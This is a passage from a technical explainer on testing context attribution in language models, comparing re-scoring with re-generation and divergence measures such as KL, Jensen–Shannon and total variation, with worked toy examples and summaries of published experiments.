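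Deleting a token also shortens the prompt and can leave it ungrammatical. The log ratio in *Probabilistic Attribution* avoids this by averaging over every token that could stand in the same place. Let x(w) be the prompt with token w at position i. The response's average probability is

D = Σ_w p(y | x(w)) × p(w | the rest of the prompt)

and the score is log p(y | x) − log D. A language model reads from left to right, so it does not directly provide the probability of w given the words after it. The researchers obtain it with Bayes' rule, by computing how probable each candidate makes the rest of the prompt.

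Unlike the deletion score, this score has an upper limit. The sum for D includes the original token, so D is at least p(y | x) times that token's probability given the rest of the input, and the score cannot exceed minus the log of that probability. In the translation of "The dog is black", deleting "black" lowered the log-probability of the French sentence by 3.01. If "black" has a probability of 0.3 given the other English words, its averaged score is at most 1.20. A word that is almost certain given the rest of the prompt gets a score near zero or below, even if removing it would greatly change the response.

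The averaging also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million re-scorings, although the researchers suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens. They compared the method with five others on six models, using deletion curves, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a test of how well attributions predict the effects of random perturbations. It beat the others or came close in most cases, but seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. They also replaced prompt tokens with plausible alternatives and let the models answer again. Responses varied more when the replaced tokens had large positive or negative scores, which suggests that the re-scored values provide some information about newly generated text.

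### When a new wording counts as a loss

Suppose the context about the bridge also includes the caption "Opening day, 1931". After the tester deletes the sentence with the opening date, the model can still find the year in the caption, but it usually writes "The opening was in 1931". Invented probabilities for the start of the answer show the problem:

| Wording | Full context | Opening sentence deleted |
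|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "The opening was in 1931" | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model gives the right year 90% of the time in both cases, but the log-probability of the original wording drops by log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. That drop is the right result for studying where the phrasing came from, but it is misleading for studying where the model found the date.

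*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) therefore reports two measures. One is a top-k drop that uses the average log-likelihood of the response instead of the sum. The other compares the meaning of a newly generated response with that of the original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. A tester who prefers re-scoring can instead score only the token "1931" after the fixed words "The bridge opened in". This removes most of the influence of wording but leaves more of the original answer in the input.

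### When the answer already contains the deleted information

In the first table, deleting the opening date lowers the probability of "It was 70 years old in 2001" only from 0.90 to 0.88, even though the model needs the date to work out the age. The drop is small because the date still appears in the first sentence of the stored answer, which the model receives as a forced prefix. A tester who scored only the sentence about age would wrongly conclude that it hardly depends on the opening date.

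Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, using the example of an answer that gives a person's year of birth and then their age. Their own evaluation can have this problem because they score each sentence of a response with the earlier sentences in place.

Scoring the whole answer avoids the mistake in this example, because the total drop of 3.71 includes the 3.69 from the first sentence, where the date enters the answer. The trouble arises when the outcome of interest comes late, such as a final answer after a long chain of reasoning. Cho and colleagues found that generated text can soon outweigh the prompt, so a lot can leak even in a short response.

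Leakage also affects tests of methods like CAGE, which would attribute the second sentence to the opening date because the date reached it through the first sentence. A deletion test that holds the first sentence fixed and scores only the second would count this attribution as an error. The attribution can improve the test score only if the scored text includes the place where the date first appears.

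*LIFT* (2025) combines re-scoring with new generation to avoid forcing the old reasoning on the model. It replaces one step of the model's reasoning, lets the model rewrite all the later steps, and then re-scores only the original final answer. For a question q, original reasoning r, rewritten reasoning r⁽ⁱ⁾ and original answer a, the effect of changing step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

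After deleting a prompt sentence, a tester could likewise let the model write new reasoning from the shortened prompt before re-scoring the answer "70". The old reasoning then can't supply the date. But the new reasoning is a random sample, so two runs with the same deletion can give different scores.

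## What changes when the model generates a new output?

In re-generation, the tester deletes part of the input, has the model write a new output from what is left, and compares the new text with the old. The tester can compare only what matters for the question, such as the year in an answer, so a change of wording need not count as a loss. However, the result depends on the method of comparison and also on chance, because the model samples its output.

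Take the bridge example again, with the caption "Opening day, 1931" in the context. To test the sentence that gives the opening date, the tester takes these steps:

1. Generate a number of answers from the full context and note the year in each.
2. Delete the sentence from the context.
3. Generate the same number of answers from the shortened context, with the same decoding settings.
4. Compare how often the answers give 1931.

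In the invented figures, the model gives 1931 in 90% of its answers both times, so the effect is zero. Re-scoring the original wording gave a drop of 1.39, only because the model now tends to write "The opening was in 1931".

Re-generation also prevents the model from getting the opening date from the stored answer. If the caption is missing too, the model has to guess the date, and the age it then calculates for 2001 will usually be wrong. Re-scoring hid this effect because the first sentence of the stored answer still supplied the date.

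Re-generation doesn't need log-probabilities, so it works with commercial services that return only text. But it takes far more computation than re-scoring, and a single new answer per deletion is rarely enough to distinguish a real effect from chance.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for new text

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapted the two ERASER scores to re-generation. An attribution picks out the prompt sentences x_S that most influenced one target sentence y_T of the response. The model then writes one new response from those sentences alone and another from the rest of the prompt. A function F measures how much of the target sentence survives in each:

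generative sufficiency = F(response to x_S, y_T)

generative comprehensiveness = F(response to x \ x_S, y_T)

faithfulness gap = sufficiency − comprehensiveness

These scores take their names from ERASER but reverse its directions, because they measure what remains rather than what is lost. A good attribution therefore has high sufficiency, low comprehensiveness and a large gap between the two.

The researchers tried three versions of F:

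- For entailment, a separate model judges whether the new response implies the target sentence. It has three outputs, for "implies", "contradicts" and "neither". F ignores "neither" and is the probability of "implies" computed from the other two.
- For cosine similarity, an embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and F is the highest cosine between the target sentence and any sentence of the new response.
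- For log-likelihood, the tester re-scores the target sentence instead of generating a new response. F is 0 if its log-probability is no higher than with an empty prompt and 1 if it is at least as high as with the full prompt.

Rezaee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on WikiBio, a collection of the fact tables that accompany Wikipedia biographies. They turned each table entry into a sentence, such as "The debutyear is 1993", and told the models to write a biography from these facts alone. They averaged the entailment and cosine scores over three random seeds. The table shows the faithfulness gaps for Llama.

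| Source of the attribution | Entailment (new text) | Cosine (new text) | Log-likelihood (original sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own ratings | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI is the researchers' own method. It trains a small network on a model's past responses, and the network can then pick out sentences without querying the model again. This version of LIME removes random sets of sentences, collects up to 1,000 new responses per prompt, and fits a linear model to the BERTScore similarity between those responses and the target sentence. String matching picks the prompt sentences that share names, numbers and other content words with the target.

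String matching ranks near the bottom by entailment and far ahead by log-likelihood. A biography sentence repeats names and dates from the prompt, so its exact tokens stay probable as long as the sentences containing them remain. The cosine results suggest that the reversal has a cause other than re-scoring, because switching from entailment to cosine similarity changed the ranking more than switching from new text to re-scoring did. Cosine similarity also applies to new text, but its ranking of all eight methods in the experiment is almost the same as the log-likelihood ranking, with only neighbouring methods changing places.

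Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as their gold standard because it tolerates paraphrase, but their version handles omissions poorly. If a new biography leaves out the player's birthplace, it neither implies nor contradicts a sentence about the birthplace. Because their version ignores "neither", the score depends only on the outputs for entailment and contradiction, which mean little in this case, and it can easily land near 0.5. This may be one reason why comprehensiveness stayed high (0.512 for ESCI) even after the supposedly important sentences were removed. The researchers attribute the high score to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory.

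The gap also depends on how many sentences an attribution selects, since every sentence with a positive score counts as selected. A method that selects more sentences leaves less material for the comprehensiveness test. The gap's calculation also leaves out a second biography generated from the full prompt, which would show how often the target sentence survives when nothing is removed. This comparison matters because the models make mistakes. In one example, the prompt gives a baseball player's year of birth as 1969 and Llama wrote 1968, so a more accurate second attempt would contradict the first.

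### Do the two modes produce the same attributions?

The faithfulness gap tests finished attributions, but re-scoring and re-generation can also be used to compute attributions. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the results. Its framework, MExGen, drops parts of the input and uses a function called a scalarizer to express the effect on the model as a number. The Log Prob scalarizer re-scores the original output and divides its log-probability by its number of tokens. For a single output, this division does not change the ranking of input parts, because the number of tokens is the same for every deletion.

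The other five scalarizers need only text, and each compares the new output with the original. Sim uses the cosine between their embeddings, BERT uses BERTScore, and Log NLI uses the log-odds that the original implies the new output. BART and SUMM measure the probability that an auxiliary language model assigns to the original output when given the new one.

MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, which reduces the number of model runs. The paper combines this approach with three attribution algorithms. The first drops one part at a time. The second, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME that drops only a few parts at once. The third, L-SHAP, averages the effect of dropping a part over different combinations of its neighbours.

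The tasks were summarising news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail and answering questions about paragraphs from SQuAD. Log-probabilities were available for two small models, DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large. For the larger Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B, the researchers used a service that returned only text. They tested each combination of model and data set on 500 or 1,000 examples.

They then computed the rank correlation between attributions from different scalarizers, averaged over examples. The table shows how well each text-only scalarizer agreed with Log Prob.

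| Scalarizer | DistilBART on XSUM, with C-LIME | Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, with L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Log NLI | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BART | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-only scalarizers agreed much better with each other, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 in the summarisation experiment and 0.77 to 0.89 in the other. Moving from re-scoring to re-generation thus changed the ranking of the input parts about as much as changing the score and conditioning did in Nguyen's experiments.

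The text-only scalarizers probably agree partly because they all compare the same texts. If dropping a phrase leaves the model's summary unchanged, all five record no effect, while Log Prob still registers a small shift in probability. Many parts of a news article have little influence on its summary, and their order under any scalarizer may be close to arbitrary. This would lower the correlation with Log Prob, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the scalarizers agree on the parts that matter.

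The deletion tests suggest that a rank correlation of about 0.5 is compatible with considerable agreement about the most important parts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measured the resulting change with several scalarizers. Attributions usually did best when the test used the scalarizer that had produced them, which is the same circularity seen with ContextCite. But the Log Prob attributions also did well when the test compared newly generated text. Attributions from BERTScore could beat PartitionSHAP, an existing method that used log-probabilities, even when the test measured log-probability.

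The researchers recommend Log Prob when log-probabilities are available, and BERTScore as the closest substitute when they are not. Results from Rezaee and colleagues independently support using log-probabilities. They fitted one version of LIME to re-scored log-likelihoods and another to newly generated responses. On new text from Llama, judged by entailment, the gap was 0.149 for the re-scored version and 0.131 for the other. The difference is not much larger than the variation between the three seeds (standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.011), but re-scoring at least did no worse on a test that should favour re-generation.

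By contrast, of 88 machine-learning practitioners who compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries, 57% thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better and 35% chose the Log Prob version. These preferences are evidence about the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness, since the participants could not observe what the model relied on.

The mode of testing can change how good a method looks even when the order of the methods stays the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Granite-3.3-8B to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary it had written. On XSUM, with C-LIME as MExGen's algorithm, the area under the curve was 9.5 for the model's ranking and 18.9 for MExGen when both used log-probabilities, a ratio of about half. When both used BARTScore on new text, the areas were 12.4 and 15.4, a ratio of about four fifths. In the WikiBio experiment,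 Gemma's ratings for its own sentences had the largest gap of any method by entailment (0.289) but a negative gap by cosine (−0.065).

These outputs are all short summaries, short answers or single sentences, which leave little room for the beginning to change while the conclusion stays the same. The two modes should differ most when that happens.

### What the average over many re-scored outputs measures

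Re-scoring and re-generation look like rivals, but there is an exact link between them. P and Q are the distributions over complete outputs for the original and the perturbed input. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the drop in log-probability is a sum over steps:

log P(y) − log Q(y) = Σₜ log [ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Suppose the tester samples y from the original input many times and averages the drop. Each output turns up in proportion to P(y), so the average approaches

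Σ_y P(y) × log [ P(y) / Q(y) ] = KL(P‖Q)

This is the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The chain rule also splits it by step:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here E is the average over prefixes that the model generates from the original input. Terms after the end of an output count as zero. At each step, the formula compares the two next-token distributions after the same prefix.

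P and Q are the distributions of outputs that the model generates freely from the original and perturbed inputs. A tester can estimate how far apart they are without generating anything from the perturbed input, by sampling outputs from the original input, scoring each one under both inputs and averaging the differences.

The three wordings of the bridge answer show the calculation. "The bridge opened in 1931" falls from 0.80 to 0.20, "The opening was in 1931" rises from 0.10 to 0.70, and "anything else", which we can treat as one output, stays at 0.10. The drops are 1.39, −1.95 and 0. Weighted by their original probabilities, they average

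0.80 × 1.39 + 0.10 × (−1.95) + 0.10 × 0 = 0.91

A tester who re-scores only the greedy output gets 1.39, which is one term of the average. A single term can be larger or smaller than the divergence. It can be negative, although the divergence never is, and it can be zero even when the probabilities of other outputs have changed a lot. *Probabilistic Attribution* sampled 500 responses in its experiments and re-scored only the most frequent one. Averaging the drops over all 500 would have estimated the divergence, but it would have taken 500 times as much computation per perturbation.

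The link holds only if the log-probabilities describe the distribution the tester samples from. If the model samples at a temperature of 0.7 and the tester computes probabilities at a temperature of 1, the average is no longer KL(P‖Q). The score must also include the end-of-sequence token, or P and Q are not distributions over complete outputs. If the decoder excludes unlikely tokens, Q may give a sampled output a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Unlike some other divergences, the average also gives little weight to outputs that become common only after the perturbation.

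### When the ranking reverses

The divergence covers the whole output, including parts that are of no interest. Suppose a generator answers the question about the bridge's age with an opening phrase ("Sure" or "Certainly"), a reasoning step ("It opened in 1931" or "It opened in 1913") and an answer (70 or 88 years). The opening phrase doesn't affect what follows, and the answer matches the reasoning step 99% of the time.

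The input has two features. Feature a, the word "please", affects only the first phrase of the output. Feature b, the sentence with the opening date, affects only the reasoning step. The table gives invented probabilities for the parts of the most likely output, "Sure. It opened in 1931. 70 years."

| Input | "Sure" | "1931" | "70" after "1931" | Likeliest original output | "70" by any route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
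| complete | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.802 | 0.892 |
| without a | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.089 | 0.892 |
| without b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.446 | 0.500 |

The last column gives the probability of the answer, summed over every way of reaching it. With the complete input, the model writes "1931" and then "70" with probability 0.9 × 0.99, and "1913" and then "70" with probability 0.1 × 0.01, for a total of 0.892.

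Several tests on the same generator now lead to different conclusions. The first three rows are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| Measure | Effect of deleting a | Effect of deleting b |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-probability of the likeliest output | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| The same drop averaged over sampled outputs, KL(P‖Q) | 1.76 | 0.37 |
| Drop for the answer alone, with the earlier steps fixed | 0 | 0 |
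| Change in the probability of answering "70" | 0 | 0.39 |

Re-scoring the most likely output makes "please" look almost four times as important as the opening date, even though the answer depends heavily on the date and not at all on "please". An attribution that correctly ranked the date first would therefore fail a deletion test based on the re-scored output.

Averaging over many sampled outputs removes the dependence on one output, but it does not restore the right order, because the opening phrase still counts as much as anything else. Re-scoring only the answer does not help either. Once "It opened in 1931" is in the prefix, "70" has a probability of 0.99 whatever the tester deleted, so both effects vanish.

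The tester needs the total probability of all outputs that lead to the outcome. This toy generator has only four routes to each answer, each combining one phrase with one reasoning step, so the tester adds four products. A language model has far too many routes to add up, so the tester generates new outputs and counts how often "70" appears. The reversal is not a defect of re-scoring for someone who wants to explain the complete text, because the opening phrase's probability did change the most in that text.

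The divergence between complete outputs still limits how much outcomes can have changed, because grouping outputs by their answer can lower the divergence but can't raise it. In the example, the divergence between the distributions of answers is 0 for a and 0.35 for b, compared with 1.76 and 0.37 for complete outputs. If a tester re-scores many samples and finds a divergence close to zero, no outcome can have changed much, and the tester doesn't need to generate new outputs. If the divergence is large, outcomes may or may not have changed much. The drop for a single greedy output gives no such guarantee, whether it is small or large.

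The model has to sample its new outputs for this to work. Suppose deleting b changed the probabilities at the reasoning step to 0.51 for "1931" and 0.49 for "1913". Greedy decoding would still produce "1931" and "70", so the test would show no effect. If the two probabilities were swapped, the test would show that the answer had changed completely, even though the probability of "70" is close to 0.5 in both cases.

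### What happened in model editing

Researchers in model editing have compared forced and free-running tests on a large scale. Model editing corrects a fact, such as the name of a person's spouse, by changing some of a model's parameters without retraining the whole model. To check an edit, researchers usually gave the model a question and its correct answer, and counted how many of the answer's tokens the model ranked first given the correct tokens before them.

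Published success rates on this kind of test were around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models answer questions in the ordinary way. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three well-known collections and used six editing methods to try to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to questions it had got wrong. On average, the edited model answered only 38.5% of these questions correctly.

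Teacher forcing accounts for only part of that gap, because the realistic test also added instructions to the question, let the model stop on its own, and had another language model judge the whole answer instead of counting matching tokens. Yang and colleagues varied these settings one at a time on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. The table shows the effect of teacher forcing alone, with every output cut to the length of the correct answer and scored by the share of matching tokens.

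| Editing method | Question only, forced | Question only, free | With instructions, forced | With instructions, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.851 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.786 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.412 | 0.036 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.838 | 0.592 |

Compared with teacher forcing, free generation lowered the scores by an average of 4 percentage points for the bare question and 19 points with instructions. Teacher forcing tended to inflate the scores of weaker edits more. For GRACE with instructions, the teacher-forced score was more than ten times the free-generation score. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to error propagation, since in free generation a wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one.

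Letting the model stop by itself lowered the average score at least as much, by 61 points for the bare question and 20 points with instructions, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. One edited model gave the right answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and then repeated the name. A test that ends with the last token of the correct answer can't detect the repetition.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier an answer's later tokens can be to predict when the earlier ones are forced. After "Massachusetts", for example, the tokens of "Institute of Technology" are easy to predict even for a model that has not learned where the person in question works. The paper tests Llama3-8B-Instruct before any edit on 2,000 factual questions. On the 67% of questions where the model's own response disagreed with the reference answer, the model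 never ranked every token of that answer first, yet 37.6% of the individual tokens counted as correct under teacher forcing. Where the response agreed with the reference, the figure was only slightly higher, at 40.6%.

### What carries over to deletion tests

An edit changes the model and a deletion changes its input, but in both cases the forced prefix makes later tokens easier to predict, as the stored answer about the bridge did. A tester who counts matching tokens one by one, or scores only the end of the output, can therefore underestimate a deletion's effect.

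The editing results do not show that the probability of a complete output is wrong. Suppose a model gives the four words of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" probabilities of 0.01, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, counting each word as one token. The forced test may count three of the four as matches, for a score of 75%. The product of the probabilities is about 0.009, which is how often the model would write this answer when sampling at a temperature of 1, ignoring the decision to stop. The forced test misleads because, unlike the product, it counts each token equally.

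The same holds for greedy decoding. If every token of an answer is the model's top choice after the tokens before it, greedy decoding produces that answer. Forced and free scores can therefore differ only when the forced answer is partly wrong, which is why FT-M's perfect score for the bare question did not fall when the model generated freely.

Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid teacher forcing in tests. That is sound advice for editing, where people want to know what the model will answer, but it is too broad for attribution, because a span-level contract concerns the original text, which is what re-scoring measures. The size of the overestimate does not transfer either, since it comes from edited models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and varies widely between editing methods. The lesson about stopping does apply directly, so a re-scored output should include its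 end-of-sequence token, whose probability falls if the perturbed input makes the model more likely to continue.

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answer and computing the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the edit, at the last token of the question. No answer token can leak into this measure, because the model has not written any yet. This divergence is the t = 1 term in the chain-rule formula. It is a reasonable choice when the model answers immediately, but in a deletion test on a model that reasons first, it would miss most of the effects that matter. For the toy generator, the first step is the opening phrase, so the measure would be 1.76 for "please" and 0 for the opening date.

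## Which measure of difference should be used?

A deletion test on a generator requires a single number for how far apart the distributions P and Q are. That number depends on what the tester compares and which formula they use. In the example of the bridge's age, which feature looks more important depends on what the tester compares, but the common formulas all give the same ranking.

### What to compare

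A tester can compare the two distributions at four levels:

- **Next-step distributions** give the probability of every possible token after a fixed prefix, so they leave out whatever a deletion does by changing earlier tokens.
- **Whole trajectories** include every effect of a deletion, even a change of wording.
- **Outcomes** keep only the part that matters for the question, such as the final answer or whether a program passes its tests.
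- **Meanings** keep the content of a text and drop its wording. They are useful for summaries and open-ended answers, which have no short outcome to read off.

Deleting feature a, the word "please", changes only the opening phrase of the answer. Deleting feature b, the sentence with the opening date, changes the year in the reasoning step and therefore the answer.

### Four divergences

The four standard formulas apply to any of these levels as long as the probabilities are known. In each formula, y runs over the things compared, such as whole trajectories or answers:

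KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

H(P, Q) = √( 1 − Σ √(P(y) Q(y)) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, the total variation distance and the Hellinger distance all measure the difference between two distributions, P and Q. All four are zero when P and Q are identical. The table gives their values for the bridge example, with KL and JS in nats.

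| Measure | Whole output, without a | Whole output, without b | Answer, without a | Answer, without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 1.758 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.351 |
| Total variation | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.392 |
| Hellinger | 0.632 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.316 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.368 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.096 |

Every formula ranks "please" first when applied to the whole output and the opening date first when applied to the answer. A tester who cares about the answer can't correct the ranking by replacing KL with another divergence that still compares whole outputs.

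Total variation (TV) is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest change in the probability of any event, so deleting b can't change the probability of any yes-or-no outcome by more than 0.4. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) give another interpretation in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. If someone sees one output and has to guess which of two equally likely inputs produced it, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 90% for a and 70% for b.

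KL has no upper limit, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the context also contains a misprint, "opened in 1913", and deleting it lowers the probability of "1913" from 0.1 to 0.0005. KL(P‖Q) is then 0.44 for the misprint and 0.37 for the opening date, which makes the misprint look more important. KL(Q‖P) reverses the ranking, with 0.10 for the misprint and 0.51 for the date. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, object to KL partly because such reversals are possible and an attribution task gives no reason to prefer either order.

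Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit. Its square root is a true distance, as *AdaSD* (2025) notes, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

However, only KL adds up over steps. If the tester deletes both a and b, the KL values for the two steps, 1.758 and 0.368, add up to the KL divergence for the whole output, 2.126. The Jensen–Shannon values for the steps add up to 0.470, but the divergence for the whole output is 0.406. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains the gap. After a given prefix, the average distribution M has to weight the two models by how likely each was to produce that prefix, so the exact decomposition uses a skewed Jensen–Shannon divergence whose weights change from step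 to step.

Hellinger distance is also symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. The sum inside its formula measures overlap, and overlaps multiply when steps are independent, so deleting both features leaves an overlap of 0.600 × 0.894 = 0.537, or a distance of 0.68.

### Why grouping outputs cannot raise a divergence

As noted in the previous section, grouping outputs by their answer can't raise the KL divergence. It can't raise the other three measures either, and this general rule is called the data-processing inequality.

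For total variation, the reason is that changes in probability can cancel. The generator has four routes to "70", and the change in the probability of "70" is the sum of the changes for those routes. If some routes become more likely and others less likely, their changes partly cancel. The absolute change for "70" therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes for its routes.

For KL, the chain rule splits the divergence into a part for the answer and a part for the route taken to it:

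KL(whole output) = KL(answer) + average KL(route, given the answer)

For b, this is 0.368 = 0.351 + 0.017. For a, it is 1.758 = 0 + 1.758, because "please" affects only the route. The last term is never negative, so the answer's divergence can't exceed the total.

The inequality holds for any procedure that treats all outputs alike, even a random one such as a language model that grades each answer. It no longer holds if the grade also depends on which input produced the answer. It applies only to exact values, so estimates from samples can violate it by chance.

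Price and colleagues cite Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). It implies that if the KL divergence between whole outputs is 0.02 nats, no outcome's probability can have changed by more than 0.1.

### When the decoder discards unlikely tokens

Many decoders sample only from the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens.

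Suppose the bridge example uses top-p sampling with p = 0.8. With the complete input, "Sure" has a probability of 0.9, so the decoder keeps only "Sure". Without "please", it keeps only "Certainly". The perturbed generator can no longer produce "Sure", so KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence reach their maximums of 1 and 0.69. If the tester deletes the opening date instead, the decoder keeps both years. KL(P‖Q) is then 0.69, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the original generator never produces "1913".

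Price and colleagues found the same problem without perturbing any input. They ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, with identical weights and top-k sampling at k = 20. For outputs of 500 tokens, they estimated a total variation distance of 0.586 between the two programs. About half of this came from outputs containing a token that one program had excluded, for which the KL divergence is infinite. Total variation was still usable, but its high value shows that merely switching serving programs can greatly change the distribution of a long text. On long outputs, a total variation of 0.6 after a deletion may therefore be weak evidence that the deleted words mattered.

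One workaround is to replace zeros with a small probability. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) clips probabilities at 10⁻¹² before comparing next-token distributions. This keeps the KL divergence finite, but its value then depends mostly on the chosen floor. For "Sure" in the truncated example, clipping at 10⁻¹² gives 27.6 nats, while clipping at 10⁻⁶ would give 13.8.

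The tester could also compute probabilities before truncation, but the result can differ. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) finds that models trained on DNA seem to agree about as well as models trained on text. However, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the DNA models grows when nucleus sampling removes the unlikely tokens. They had seemed to agree only because each assigned roughly the same probability to every token. A test of what users receive should therefore use the truncated distributions and a measure that stays finite.

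### Estimating a divergence between language models

The previous section estimated KL by sampling outputs from the original input and averaging log P(y) − log Q(y). That average is correct in the long run, but individual terms vary a lot. After deleting b, an output with "1931" contributes 0.59 and an output with "1913" contributes −1.61. An estimate from a single sample is therefore negative one time in ten, although KL can't be negative.

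Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this variation with a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization. They still sample outputs from P, but use them only as prefixes. At every step they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, then add up the steps and average over N samples:

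KL(P‖Q) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ KL( P(· | prefix of sample n before step t) ‖ Q(· | the same prefix) )

In the bridge example, every sample now gives 0.368, because the divergence at the reasoning step is the same after either opening phrase. In general, the estimate still varies because different samples have different prefixes. It is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. It needs no extra runs of the model, since each run already produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

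Amini and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews and a version tuned to write positive ones. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The divergence was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple average and 0.11 for their method, so their method needs about half as many samples for the same precision. A popular alternative, which adds a correction to keep every term positive, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The experiment compares two models given the same prompt, whereas a deletion test compares one model given two prompts, but the mathematics is the same. The method requires a finite divergence and access to all next-token probabilities, so it can't be used with services that return only the top few.

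Total variation has no chain rule, but Price and colleagues show that the tester can estimate it from the same re-scored samples:

TV(P, Q) = average over y sampled from P of max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y))

After deleting b, an output with "1931" contributes 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.444 and an output with "1913" contributes 0. The average is 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.4, as in the table. Because every term lies between 0 and 1, 738 samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the length of the output.

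The computed probabilities must match those the model used to generate the text. Price and colleagues found that the built-in scoring functions of vLLM and SGLang run different code from generation and give biased results. They therefore fed each stored text back through the generation code, forcing one token at a time. The estimate still depended on batch size. For the same outputs, it was 0.586 at the original batch size of 512, 0.363 at 256 and 0.423 at 1,024.

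Estimating either divergence for whole outputs from text alone is usually impractical, because two long samples are almost never identical. Price and colleagues' method for this case needs a service that can continue any prefix. The number of queries grows as n²K/ε², where n is the length, K the number of tokens the decoder can choose from at a step, and ε the permitted error. If token probabilities are available, it grows as n/ε². For 500 tokens, K = 20 and an error of 0.1, these expressions give 500 million and 50,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For an outcome with only a few values, such as "70" or "88", the tester can count how often each value occurs.

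### Jensen–Shannon divergence for context attribution

Li and colleagues use next-step distributions to find the sentence in a context that supports an answer. Their method, ARC-JSD, generates a response and keeps it fixed. It then removes one context sentence at a time and compares the next-token distributions at every position of the response:

score(c) = Σₜ JS( P(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), Q_c(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

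Here y is the stored response and Q_c is the model's distribution without sentence c. Re-scoring uses only the probability of each token in the response. This score also includes changes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write, and it shows where in the response a sentence matters. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" had the highest divergence.

The tests of ARC-JSD used up to 1,000 questions from each of three data sets (TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue) and four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A method succeeded if the data set marks its highest-scoring sentence as evidence. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the other methods, which included ContextCite. ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence. MuSiQue contexts average 94 sentences, so ARC-JSD is slower on that data set than ContextCite with 32 runs.

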